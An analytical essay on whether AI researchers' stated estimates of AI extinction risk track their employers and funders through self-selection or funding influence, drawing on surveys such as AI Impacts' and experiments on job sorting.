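# Self-selection versus funding influence in researchers' views on AI risk

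## The question and the people it concerns

AI researchers disagree widely about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity, and their answers often suit whoever pays them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 to start a nonprofit that warns about AI's dangers, thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping develop deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. The blogger Alexander (2026) cites both men in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which argues that the companies' own warnings are sincere. Kokotajlo's figure is a high *extinction estimate*, the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity.

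People explain such a contrast in two ways. One is that funding shapes views, so a researcher who lives on grants from donors who fear AI comes to fear it too, or at least to say so, while a researcher who makes a living from AI products comes to think them safe. The other is that the views come first, so worried people go to work for worried donors and people who see little danger build products. Kokotajlo's history fits the second explanation better. According to Alexander, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. It is hard to attribute his worry to money when he risked that much by acting on it. Still, this is one biography, and it doesn't show where he acquired the worry or how his colleagues since then have affected the number.

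The general question is how much of the link between researchers' views on AI risk and who pays them comes from self-selection, and how much from the influence of funding. It concerns what researchers believe and say about risk, not whether money biases the results of particular experiments.

### Who pays

Most of the researchers in question get their money from frontier labs, safety funders, universities or governments.

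A *frontier lab* is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires by selling their shares, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). A lab researcher who is surveyed about the dangers of AI may therefore own shares in a company that builds it.

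A *safety funder* is a philanthropic body that pays for work on reducing risks from advanced AI. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026 on its current course. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Across all its causes, Coefficient Giving also directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Its managers have conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic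 money for AI safety, so its taste in researchers can shape the whole field of grantees.

Universities employ much of the rest of the field. Alexander describes the 1,580 conference authors whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2024 as mostly academics with no company affiliation. But the other funders can still influence academics, who commonly depend on outside grants to pay for students, equipment and computing time.

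Government funding varies widely in size. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in the autumn of 2026 to LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, according to its founder Yoshua Bengio's open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). In April 2025, the British government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded. The commentator Kahl (2026) objects in *One Expert, Many Seats* that nobody visibly checks how Bengio's several official and funded roles fit together. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. A critique in Tech Policy Press rightly points out that naming donors does not manage their influence.

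These groups overlap. Frontier labs employ some of the most worried researchers in the field. Joe Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August 2026, then left for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are. Two weeks after leaving, Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), "Humanity may not survive this transition." Benton would have counted as an industry researcher in a July survey and as a nonprofit researcher in one taken after the move.

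AI safety funders and AI companies also have financial ties. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and a spokesperson says the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Pollard values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offering price, roughly fourteen times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. Nobody knows how much of that money will go to AI safety, or when. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has written that the company's employees could become "a major source of donations" for the kind of nonprofit that might review the company's safety claims.

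The possible recipients differ in whose money they accept, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* sets out. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and has a $68 million renewal from Coefficient Giving, does accept money from large labs. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own primary funder. The same problem arises in public bodies. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses. The label "company researcher" or "safety grantee" therefore identifies who pays a researcher now, but often gives little information about other money the researcher could receive.

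### Three mechanisms

*Self-selection* means that researchers choose or leave jobs and funders because of views they already hold. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh describes joining Anthropic in 2024 largely out of a belief that it picked people who cared about doing good and would take the risks seriously, and leaving in 2026 partly because that confidence was gone.

*Selection by funders* means that funders and employers choose people who already hold certain views. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. A candidate who finds the idea absurd presumably does worse in that interview than one who has thought about it for years.

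*Funding influence* is a change in a researcher's held or stated views caused by the source of their funding. A *held view* is what the researcher believes about AI risk, and a *stated view* is what the researcher says when asked or in public. The distinction matters because surveys and newspapers record only stated views, which can change while held views stay the same.

Ines, a hypothetical researcher, lives on a grant from a safety funder. In a survey, she puts the chance of extinction at 30%, well above most of her field. At least four histories could explain her answer, which is why the mechanisms are so hard to tell apart.

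In one scenario, Ines already put the risk at 30% when she was a student. She turned down a better-paid job at a software company and applied to the safety funder because she thought the problem was urgent. This is self-selection, and the grant has not changed her views.

In another case, Ines also put the risk at 30%, but she had no particular plans and applied everywhere. So did a classmate with equally good marks who put the risk at 3%. The selection was therefore made by the safety funder, whose staff turned the classmate down and found Ines's proposal more convincing because it started from a danger they recognised.

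Or Ines began at 5%. After two years in an office where everybody around her said 30% or more, reading what they read and hearing few objections, she sincerely came to believe 30%. Funding influence has changed her held view. (She may also have become better informed; influence need not be corruption.)

Finally, Ines started at 5% and still believes 5%, but she writes 30% because her grant is up for renewal and she suspects that a low number would look odd to the people who decide.

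In every case, the survey would record that Ines has a safety grant and an estimate of 30%. A field full of people who share any one of these histories would show the same correlation between safety funding and high estimates. The same ambiguity would arise if Ines worked at an AI company and gave an estimate of 1%. She might have chosen the company because she saw little danger, passed interviews that screened out worried candidates, or become less worried on the job. She might also be keeping her worries to herself. Real careers mix these explanations, and someone who joins an AI company out of worry can change her mind there.

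### Company money stands accused of both calm and alarm

People who allege funding influence do not always claim that company money makes researchers calmer about AI risk and philanthropic money makes them more afraid.

The older and more intuitive accusation is that researchers play down AI risk because it suits their interests. In early 2026 Karnofsky, who had led the work on Anthropic's revised safety policy, argued for approaches that let companies reduce risk without slowing down. Transformer reported that critics saw this as motivated reasoning, in which someone reaches a conclusion because it is convenient. Bengio accuses himself of the same thing in his letter to researchers at the frontier labs. He admits that for a long time he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He was not on a frontier lab's payroll, though,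 so his admission is good evidence that a personal stake, such as attachment to one's work, can make a researcher less worried, but weaker evidence that a salary does.

The opposite accusation is that companies profit from sounding afraid. On 2 December 2026 VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the column and suggested that the companies may want regulation that cements their position and keeps out new competitors. An industry's success in bending rules to its own advantage is usually called regulatory capture. Alexander lists two further versions of the charge. One is that talk of extinction is a sales pitch, because a system capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work.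 The other is that such talk distracts from present harms such as plagiarism and water use.

Alexander rejects all three versions, and his best argument is about timing. Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic and now its chief executive, took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligent AI in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. Anthropic therefore cannot have caused his worry, which refutes the crude version of the charge, at least for Amodei. Business could still affect which warnings he gives today and which remedies he favours.

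Alexander's second argument is weaker. He says that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, so company money cannot be the source of the alarm. But the two groups could also be equally concerned on average if the labs attracted unusually worried people and then calmed them down, because these effects can cancel out.

People also suspect safety funding of pushing researchers' views in both directions. The more obvious suspicion is that it rewards alarm. But Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A commenter on the forum of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much safety funding grew, predicted that donors from within the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Neither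 offers proof. If they are right, some safety funding keeps its recipients worried enough to justify the research but not enough to call for closing the companies.

### What the cause of a view changes, and what it cannot settle

People cite funding to dismiss both experts who worry about AI risk and experts who don't. Whether this is fair depends on how the experts' views and funding came to be linked. If this happened only because researchers sought out funders who shared their views, or funders picked researchers who already agreed with them, then a worried expert's grant is a result of the worry, and pointing to it doesn't discredit the view. The same applies to a company researcher who saw little danger before taking the job.

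Self-selection can make funded researchers unrepresentative of their field even when funding changes nobody's views. Suppose that in a field of 1,000 researchers, 200 put the chance of extinction from AI at 30% and 800 put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. A safety funder then supports 80 researchers from the more worried group and 20 from the other, and nobody changes their mind. The grantees' average estimate is 25%, while the average among the other 900 is a little over 8%. A journalist or government committee that heard only from grantees would think the field's average was two and a half times what it is, even if every grantee answered honestly. Hearing only from company researchers could also mislead, in a direction that depends on whom the companies hire.

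Funding influence does more damage than self-selection because it affects what an individual expert says. Someone who cannot judge the technical arguments can learn from an expert's statement only to the extent that the expert would have said something different if the facts were different. Suppose Ines would give a high estimate with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. Her high estimate then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 0.8/0.2, or four. If her funder's influence would have led her to give a high estimate either way, the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is one, and a listener learns nothing from her estimate about whether the danger is real.

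A ratio of one makes her statement uninformative, but it could still be true. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to infer that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe depends on what the systems can do and how people build and control them, not on who pays the researchers. Bengio's change of mind shows that why someone holds a belief and whether it is true are separate questions. He now attributes his earlier calm to motivated reasoning, but that alone would only have given him a reason to look again. By his own account, the arrival of ChatGPT convinced him that his calm was mistaken, because it showed him that AI was much further along than he had assumed.

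## How stated risk views differ by employer and funder

Researchers' stated views on AI risk vary less by employer than the accusations on either side suggest. Company researchers and academics give nearly the same answers about extinction, and which group is slightly more worried depends on the question. The gap between some groups of AI safety specialists and the rest of the field is much wider. How views differ by funder is mostly guesswork, because the published results of the big surveys aren't broken down by who funds the respondent's work.

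### Industry and academia give the same median

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). Replies came from 2,778 people, 15% of those with working addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) compares company researchers with academics on two kinds of question.

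Everyone received the first kind. Respondents had to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. These were the median answers:

| Long-run effect on humanity | Industry | Academia |
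|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

(Each figure is the median for that outcome alone, so the columns don't add up to 100%.)

The second kind of question asked directly for an extinction estimate, and the team randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions. One version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment. Another asked how likely people's inability to control future AI systems was to cause the same outcome. The last was the same as the first but asked only about the next 100 years. The median was again 5% in both sectors.

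Company researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes but no less worried about extinction. This counts against the simple explanations that a company salary makes people dismiss extinction or that company researchers exaggerate the danger to sell products.

Equal medians for industry and academia are weaker evidence of similar views than they seem. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% for the whole sample, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. That share could also differ by ten points between industry and academia when both medians are 5%, and the paper gives only medians for the two sectors.

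The comparison also does not adjust for differences in researchers' backgrounds. The median extinction estimate was 10% among researchers who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% among those who took it in North America and Europe. Among people with twenty or more years in their field, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. If companies and universities employ different mixes of these groups, the comparison could hide an effect of the employer or suggest one that doesn't exist.

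### In 2022 the difference pointed both ways

The previous survey, in the summer of 2022, drew 738 replies from authors at two of the same conferences, a response rate of 17%. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the public data to compare the share of researchers in each sector who gave at least a 5% chance of disaster. Academics were significantly more concerned than company researchers about existential risk, but significantly less concerned about humans being unable to control AI.

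These results are hard to reconcile because extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the same pattern in the whole sample, with a median of 10% for extinction through failure to control AI and 5% for extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain the gap, but answers to the control question were again higher in the much larger 2023 sample, so the wording probably matters too.

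The sample was also small, with only 162 people answering the question about control in 2022. Even if half of them had worked in industry, which is the best case for a comparison, the gap between the sectors would need to be about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The post marks some gaps as significant, but it gives their sizes only in charts, and it made many comparisons. People could cite one half of this result to argue that companies make researchers complacent and the other half to argue that companies make them alarmed, but I would put little weight on either.

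The post also found that company researchers expected human-level AI somewhat sooner than academics did.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in 2026. The headline of its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the respondents' picture of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement doesn't break down the answers by employer.

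### Asking for worries instead of probabilities

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint repository since 2020. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 replies. About 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23% in industry or government.

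Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the share of answers naming existential risk was consistent across industry and academia. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of giving a probability. The team sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories, with Karanam sorting most of them by hand. Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and a separate category for alignment and control accounted for 4.0%.

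This agrees with the equal medians in the AI Impacts survey, although that comparison is imprecise. If company researchers answered the question at the same rate as everyone else, they made up 3.4% of those who answered, or at most about thirty people. A sample that small can rule out a large difference between the sectors but not a modest one.

Company researchers did differ from academics on other questions. More of them agreed that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%). Almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. With about fifty categories to compare, two or three gaps would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. The gap on jobs could easily be one of these, but the gaps on hype and the environment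 are probably real.

Funding influence could explain the environmental result, since AI companies run data centres that use a great deal of electricity and water. Self-selection could also explain it, because people troubled by those data centres have a reason not to join the companies. The sectors barely differed on another question where companies have an obvious interest. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether companies should need explicit permission from creators before training AI on their work, and 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said yes.

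Researchers' views on risk differed more by what they believed about the technology than by who employed them. About half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not inevitable. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Anyone comparing a frontier lab with a university department would therefore need to know what people in each place expect AI to be able to do, or they could mistake a difference in technical forecasts for an effect of who employs them.

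The London team's 3% doesn't conflict with a median estimate of 5%, though the team presents it as a corrective to talk of extinction. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance that AI ends humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have thought this way. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh of the eleven for extreme concern.

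### Safety specialists and everyone else

Risk estimates differ most when researchers are grouped by their involvement with safety. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities answered a survey before a summit they were due to attend, and agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The median was five times that of AI researchers in general in 2023.

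The comparison is rough because the summary of the summit survey doesn't limit the catastrophe to AI, and because the surveys are separated by more than two years of rapid progress, during which the field as a whole may have become more worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the results are a reason not to treat the 2023 figures as current.

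A bigger problem is that people are in this group partly because they are concerned about AI. People who think that AI poses little danger rarely become leaders in preventing it, and they have little reason to attend a summit on existential security. Self-selection alone would produce a high median among attendees, so the median doesn't show that funders or colleagues raised anyone's estimate.

The same pattern appears in milder form among ordinary researchers. In a survey of 111 people with graduate coursework or professional experience in machine learning, those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophic risk. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it a little. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a topic may improve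 people's predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are already worried.

(One table in their paper suggests a far steeper difference, with 71% of the people who had thought more giving an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%. Another table puts the same group's median for that outcome at 5%. Both can't be right if they describe the same people, so the 9% and 5% medians from the separate extinction questions are safer to use.)

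Some groups of specialists give estimates closer to the field's. Grace and colleagues also summarise a 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, who asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Fifteen experts on existential risk gave a median of 4.75%, AI experts gave 3%, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. The figure for the existential risk experts is very uncertain because the group was so small, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9% to 14%, but it is still far below 25%. The gap between specialists and the field depends a good deal on which specialists are asked, when, and about what.

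### Who answers

Most people invited to these surveys never replied, and their views may differ from those of people who did. Survey researchers call the resulting error non-response bias.

The AI Impacts team tried to limit self-selection by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and by offering $50 for taking part. The London team paid nothing. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, roughly the share of invited authors who started the survey. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a defence of AI Impacts' methods, puts the London rate at 4%, roughly the share who ended up in the analysis.

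Grace's best argument against a serious bias is that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median extinction estimate of 5%. They had little reason to answer out of alarm, and many probably didn't know who was running the survey, so it is unlikely that people already deeply worried about AI produced the headline figure.

Grace and colleagues looked up samples of people who had and hadn't replied to their survey, and found that company researchers were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. Because both sectors gave the same median answer, this underrepresentation hardly affects the overall figure. But the comparison between sectors depends heavily on which company researchers didn't reply.

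Suppose that 1,000 company researchers are invited to a survey and 400 of them are worried, meaning they put the risk at 10% or more. If 15% of the worried researchers reply and only 7.5% of the others do, the survey gets 60 replies from the first group and 45 from the second. About 57% of the replies then come from worried researchers, though only 40% of those invited are worried. If 57% of academics are worried and they reply at the same rate whatever they think, a real gap of 17 points disappears from the results. The bias could also run the other way, for instance if worried employees of AI companies prefer not to put their views in writing. Nobody can tell from the published figures which of these happened, if either did.

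A little direct evidence suggests that some people decline surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link to explain why, and twelve did. Two said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or a loss of attention to existing problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that expert surveys attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such optimism wouldn't necessarily lower their extinction estimates, because a researcher who expects very powerful AI soon may fear it more than one who expects progress to stall.

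### How the wording changes the answers

How a question is framed can change answers much more than the respondent's employer seems to. In 2023 the AI Impacts team asked some people how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain dates, and others how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the probabilities of extinction from AI given by members of the public were lower by a factor of nearly a million after they saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less suggestible than the public, but this example is a reason not to read much into a difference of a few percentage points.

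O'Donovan and colleagues' more basic objection to AI Impacts' questions is that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters with privileged knowledge and leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own open question avoids this, but it doesn't measure how likely respondents think extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at 20% and someone who puts it at zero could both write "misinformation".

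If a question's wording raises everyone's stated worry by the same amount, the reported level is too high but the difference between industry and academia is still correct. The wording biases that comparison only if researchers in the two sectors respond to it differently. The split results from 2022 hint that they might, although chance could explain those results equally well.

### AI Impacts' own funders

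Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the AI Impacts surveys, so critics have suspected the surveys themselves of funding influence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a complaint that effective altruism has been allowed to set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation, at the expense of other issues. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that she didn't know what all her colleagues believed about the risk.

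In her later defence of the survey, Grace says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the survey's funding went to the respondents. She thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it for the donors. She adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

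This is a good answer to the charge that the team bent its results, but a weaker answer to the charge that funders chose the subject. A donor who worries about extinction can pay for a survey that asks about it, without anyone changing a word to suit the donor, and the resulting figures will then dominate the debate because they are the ones available. The funder would be selecting a research project instead of a person. That wouldn't make the 5% median wrong, and it is hard to see how it could have made the medians for industry and academia equal.

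### The missing funder

Neither AI Impacts nor the London team reports results by who funds the respondent's research. Grace and colleagues break down responses by sector, region, seniority and how much thought people had given the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues tested for differences by gender, sector, optimism, belief that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and views on how well the public understands AI. Both surveys therefore put academics with grants from safety funders in the same category as academics whose laboratories depend on technology companies.

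Comparing sectors is a poor substitute for this information. Suppose that one academic in twenty is funded by safety grants and gives an extinction estimate of 25%, while the other nineteen all say 5%. The median for academia would still be 5%, and the mean would rise only from 5% to 6%. Grantees could therefore differ from their colleagues as much as the summit leaders differ from the field, with little effect on the published figures.

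The label "industry" has the same defect, since it covers researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI but also people who build fraud detection for a bank or improve the cameras in a car. The researchers whom critics suspect of serving their employer's interests work mainly at a few frontier labs, and they may be a small part of any industry sample. This mixture might help explain why company researchers look inconsistent across surveys. In the 2022 data they expected human-level AI sooner than academics did, while in the London survey they worried more about hype, a concern that is much more common among people who doubt that such AI is inevitable. Enthusiasts at the labs and sceptics at ordinary firms could produce both results, but so could differences between the samples.

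## How researchers and funders choose each other

An organisation can fill up with people who agree about AI risk without changing anyone's mind. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out the standard account of how this happens, known as the attraction-selection-attrition cycle. People apply to organisations whose members are like them, the organisations hire the applicants most like their existing staff, and employees who turn out not to fit leave. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, quote Schneider's view that the attributes of people are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". Attraction and attrition are self-selection, while hiring is selection by the employer. Grants can work the same way, depending on who applies, who wins and who asks for a renewal.

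The cycle should make people within an organisation increasingly alike, and there is some evidence that they are. In *Personality and organizations*, Benjamin Schneider, Smith and colleagues analysed personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation had relatively similar personalities. Working together could also have made them similar, although a workplace probably changes people's opinions more easily than their personalities.

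The evidence that people seek out like-minded employers is weaker. In *ASA theory*, Billsberry (2004) compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' employees and senior managers, and of other people looking for similar work. The applicants shared the values of people who wanted the same kind of work. Once Billsberry allowed for this, they had no special affinity with the company they had applied to, so they seemed to be choosing an occupation more than an employer.

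If AI researchers behave like this, someone worried about extinction might decide to work on alignment and then apply to Anthropic, a university and a nonprofit alike. This would fit the surveys, in which safety specialists differ far more from the rest of the field than company researchers differ from academics. But AI researchers may have more reason to choose between employers, because nine utility companies probably have much more similar values than a frontier lab and a group campaigning to close it.

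### Entry: the price of work that seems harmful

Someone who thinks a job does harm will usually want more money to take it. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, express this as a simple rule. (This is the economist Florian Schneider, not the psychologist.) A worker accepts a job if

*w* − *c* − *θI* ≥ *u*

where *w* is the pay, *c* is the cost of the effort, *I* is how immoral the job seems, *θ* is how much this worker minds doing immoral work, and *u* is the value of the worker's best alternative. The worse the job seems, or the more the worker minds, the higher the pay has to be.

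Suppose a frontier lab is recruiting, and four equally good researchers each have a university offer of $150,000 for equally hard work. They differ only in how dangerous they think the lab's work is.

| Researcher | Extinction estimate | Lowest pay accepted from the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | $150,000 |
| Boris | 5% | $170,000 |
| Chen | 15% | $210,000 |
| Dora | 40% | $350,000 |

To hire two people at the same salary, the lab has to offer $170,000, which Ana and Boris accept. Their average extinction estimate is 3%, compared with 27.5% for the two who choose the university. Ana also gets $20,000 more than the minimum she would have accepted. To hire a third researcher, the lab has to offer everyone $210,000. Chen then joins, and the lab's average estimate rises to 7%. A lab can fill a few positions with people who see little danger, but to hire much of the field it has to attract some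 who are uneasy.

Florian Schneider and his co-authors tested the rule on 240 participants in Zurich. Everyone first played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, at a cost to another player and to a charity. The researchers classed the 27.5% who lied for gain as less concerned about morality. Participants then competed for jobs in groups of six over 15 rounds by stating the lowest pay they would accept. In some groups, the job was to give a stranger honest advice. In the others, the job was to recommend an option that would probably cost the stranger money and reduce a donation for treating children with malaria, and to write that this option would save the most children.

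When the job was harmful, participants who had lied in the game offered to work 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. They were also 27 percentage points more likely to be in work in any given round. The two groups behaved almost identically when the job was honest, so the difference came from the harm rather than a general eagerness to earn. The harmful job paid on average about 2.6 francs more per round than the honest one, where pay settled near 2.9 francs.

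The same pattern appears outside laboratory experiments, though less conclusively. In Swiss labour data, Florian Schneider and colleagues found that hourly pay was 7% to 15% higher for each standard deviation increase in how immoral people judged an industry to be, after adjusting for workers' age, experience and other characteristics. Industries such as tobacco and credit may also pay more for reasons that the data don't capture. High salaries at frontier AI labs are even harder to interpret, because the labs compete for scarce skills and would have to pay well even if every researcher thought the work harmless.

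A more important difference between these experiments and AI is that the participants all knew the job did harm and differed in how much they minded, while AI researchers disagree about whether their work is harmful at all. In the rule, only the product *θI* matters, so a conscientious researcher who sees almost no danger could ask for the same pay as one who cares little about harm but sees great danger. Both might join a lab, but only the first would lower the lab's average estimate of extinction risk. The experiments are good evidence that people sort by conscience. They make it plausible that people also sort by their beliefs about risk, but they don't test whether people do.

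### Entry for reasons other than risk

Researchers also choose employers for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Those who preferred a career in industry had a weaker "taste for science", which includes wanting independence, publications and recognition from other scientists. They cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in applied work.

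An AI researcher might join a lab because it has more computing power than any university. Choices like this could still produce a difference in risk views between labs and universities. If people who enjoy building products also tend to be optimistic about technology, labs will attract optimists, even when no applicant considers the risk of extinction. Lab researchers would then report less worry about AI in a survey, but neither their salaries nor a judgement about the labs' safety would be the cause.

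Some scientists accept much lower pay to get what they value. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers that individual biologists received after their doctorates and found that firms that let their scientists publish offered 25% less on average. The result depended on comparing offers to the same person, presumably because the ablest scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money. But Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, found that more than 1,900 doctoral candidates differed in whether they would give up publishing for higher pay.

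Stern's method could be used to measure how much pay researchers give up because they worry about AI. A study would compare the offers that the same researcher received from labs and safety nonprofits, and note which one they accepted. This would be more informative than comparing average pay at the two kinds of employer, which also reflects differences in ability and experience.

AI researchers' trust in different companies may influence where they choose to work. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues report a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked how far respondents trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest. Respondents trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than other technology companies, and trusted Facebook least of the American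 ones. If researchers act on these opinions, they will sort themselves between companies as well as between industry and academia. But the survey question didn't cover where respondents would work, and a researcher who distrusts Facebook could still take a job there.

### Joining a lab to make it safer

Some researchers want to work at a lab because they are worried about AI risk, whereas the pay example assumed that more worried researchers want to work there less. Suppose Dora, who puts the risk at 40%, decides that she could do more to reduce it at the lab than anywhere else, and would take a pay cut to $120,000 to work there. The lab can now fill two places at $150,000, with Dora and Ana. It then employs the most and least worried of the four, and its average estimate is 20.5%, compared with 10% for Boris and Chen at the university.

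This kind of sorting may be common at Anthropic. Zarkesh, for example, joined partly in the belief that the company's staff would take the risks seriously. So self-selection need not fill frontier labs with optimists. It might also help explain why company researchers and academics give the same median extinction estimate, if worried people join for the safety work and unworried people join for other reasons.

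A second experiment by Florian Schneider and colleagues, with 354 participants, comes close to testing this choice. The harmful job was to spread a false statement about gun deaths and to move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Computer-controlled workers would take any job that no participant wanted, so refusing prevented no harm. Anyone who took the job could pay 0.2 francs to reduce the transfer from 0.6 to 0.4 francs. A participant who cared only about consequences should therefore have wanted the job.

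The more scrupulous participants still avoided the work. They offered to work 79% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had lied in the opening game, and were 21.5 percentage points less likely to be employed. They seem to have disliked being personally involved in something wrong, even when staying out helped nobody. This suggests that some researchers worried about AI risk will refuse to work at a lab however much good they could do there.

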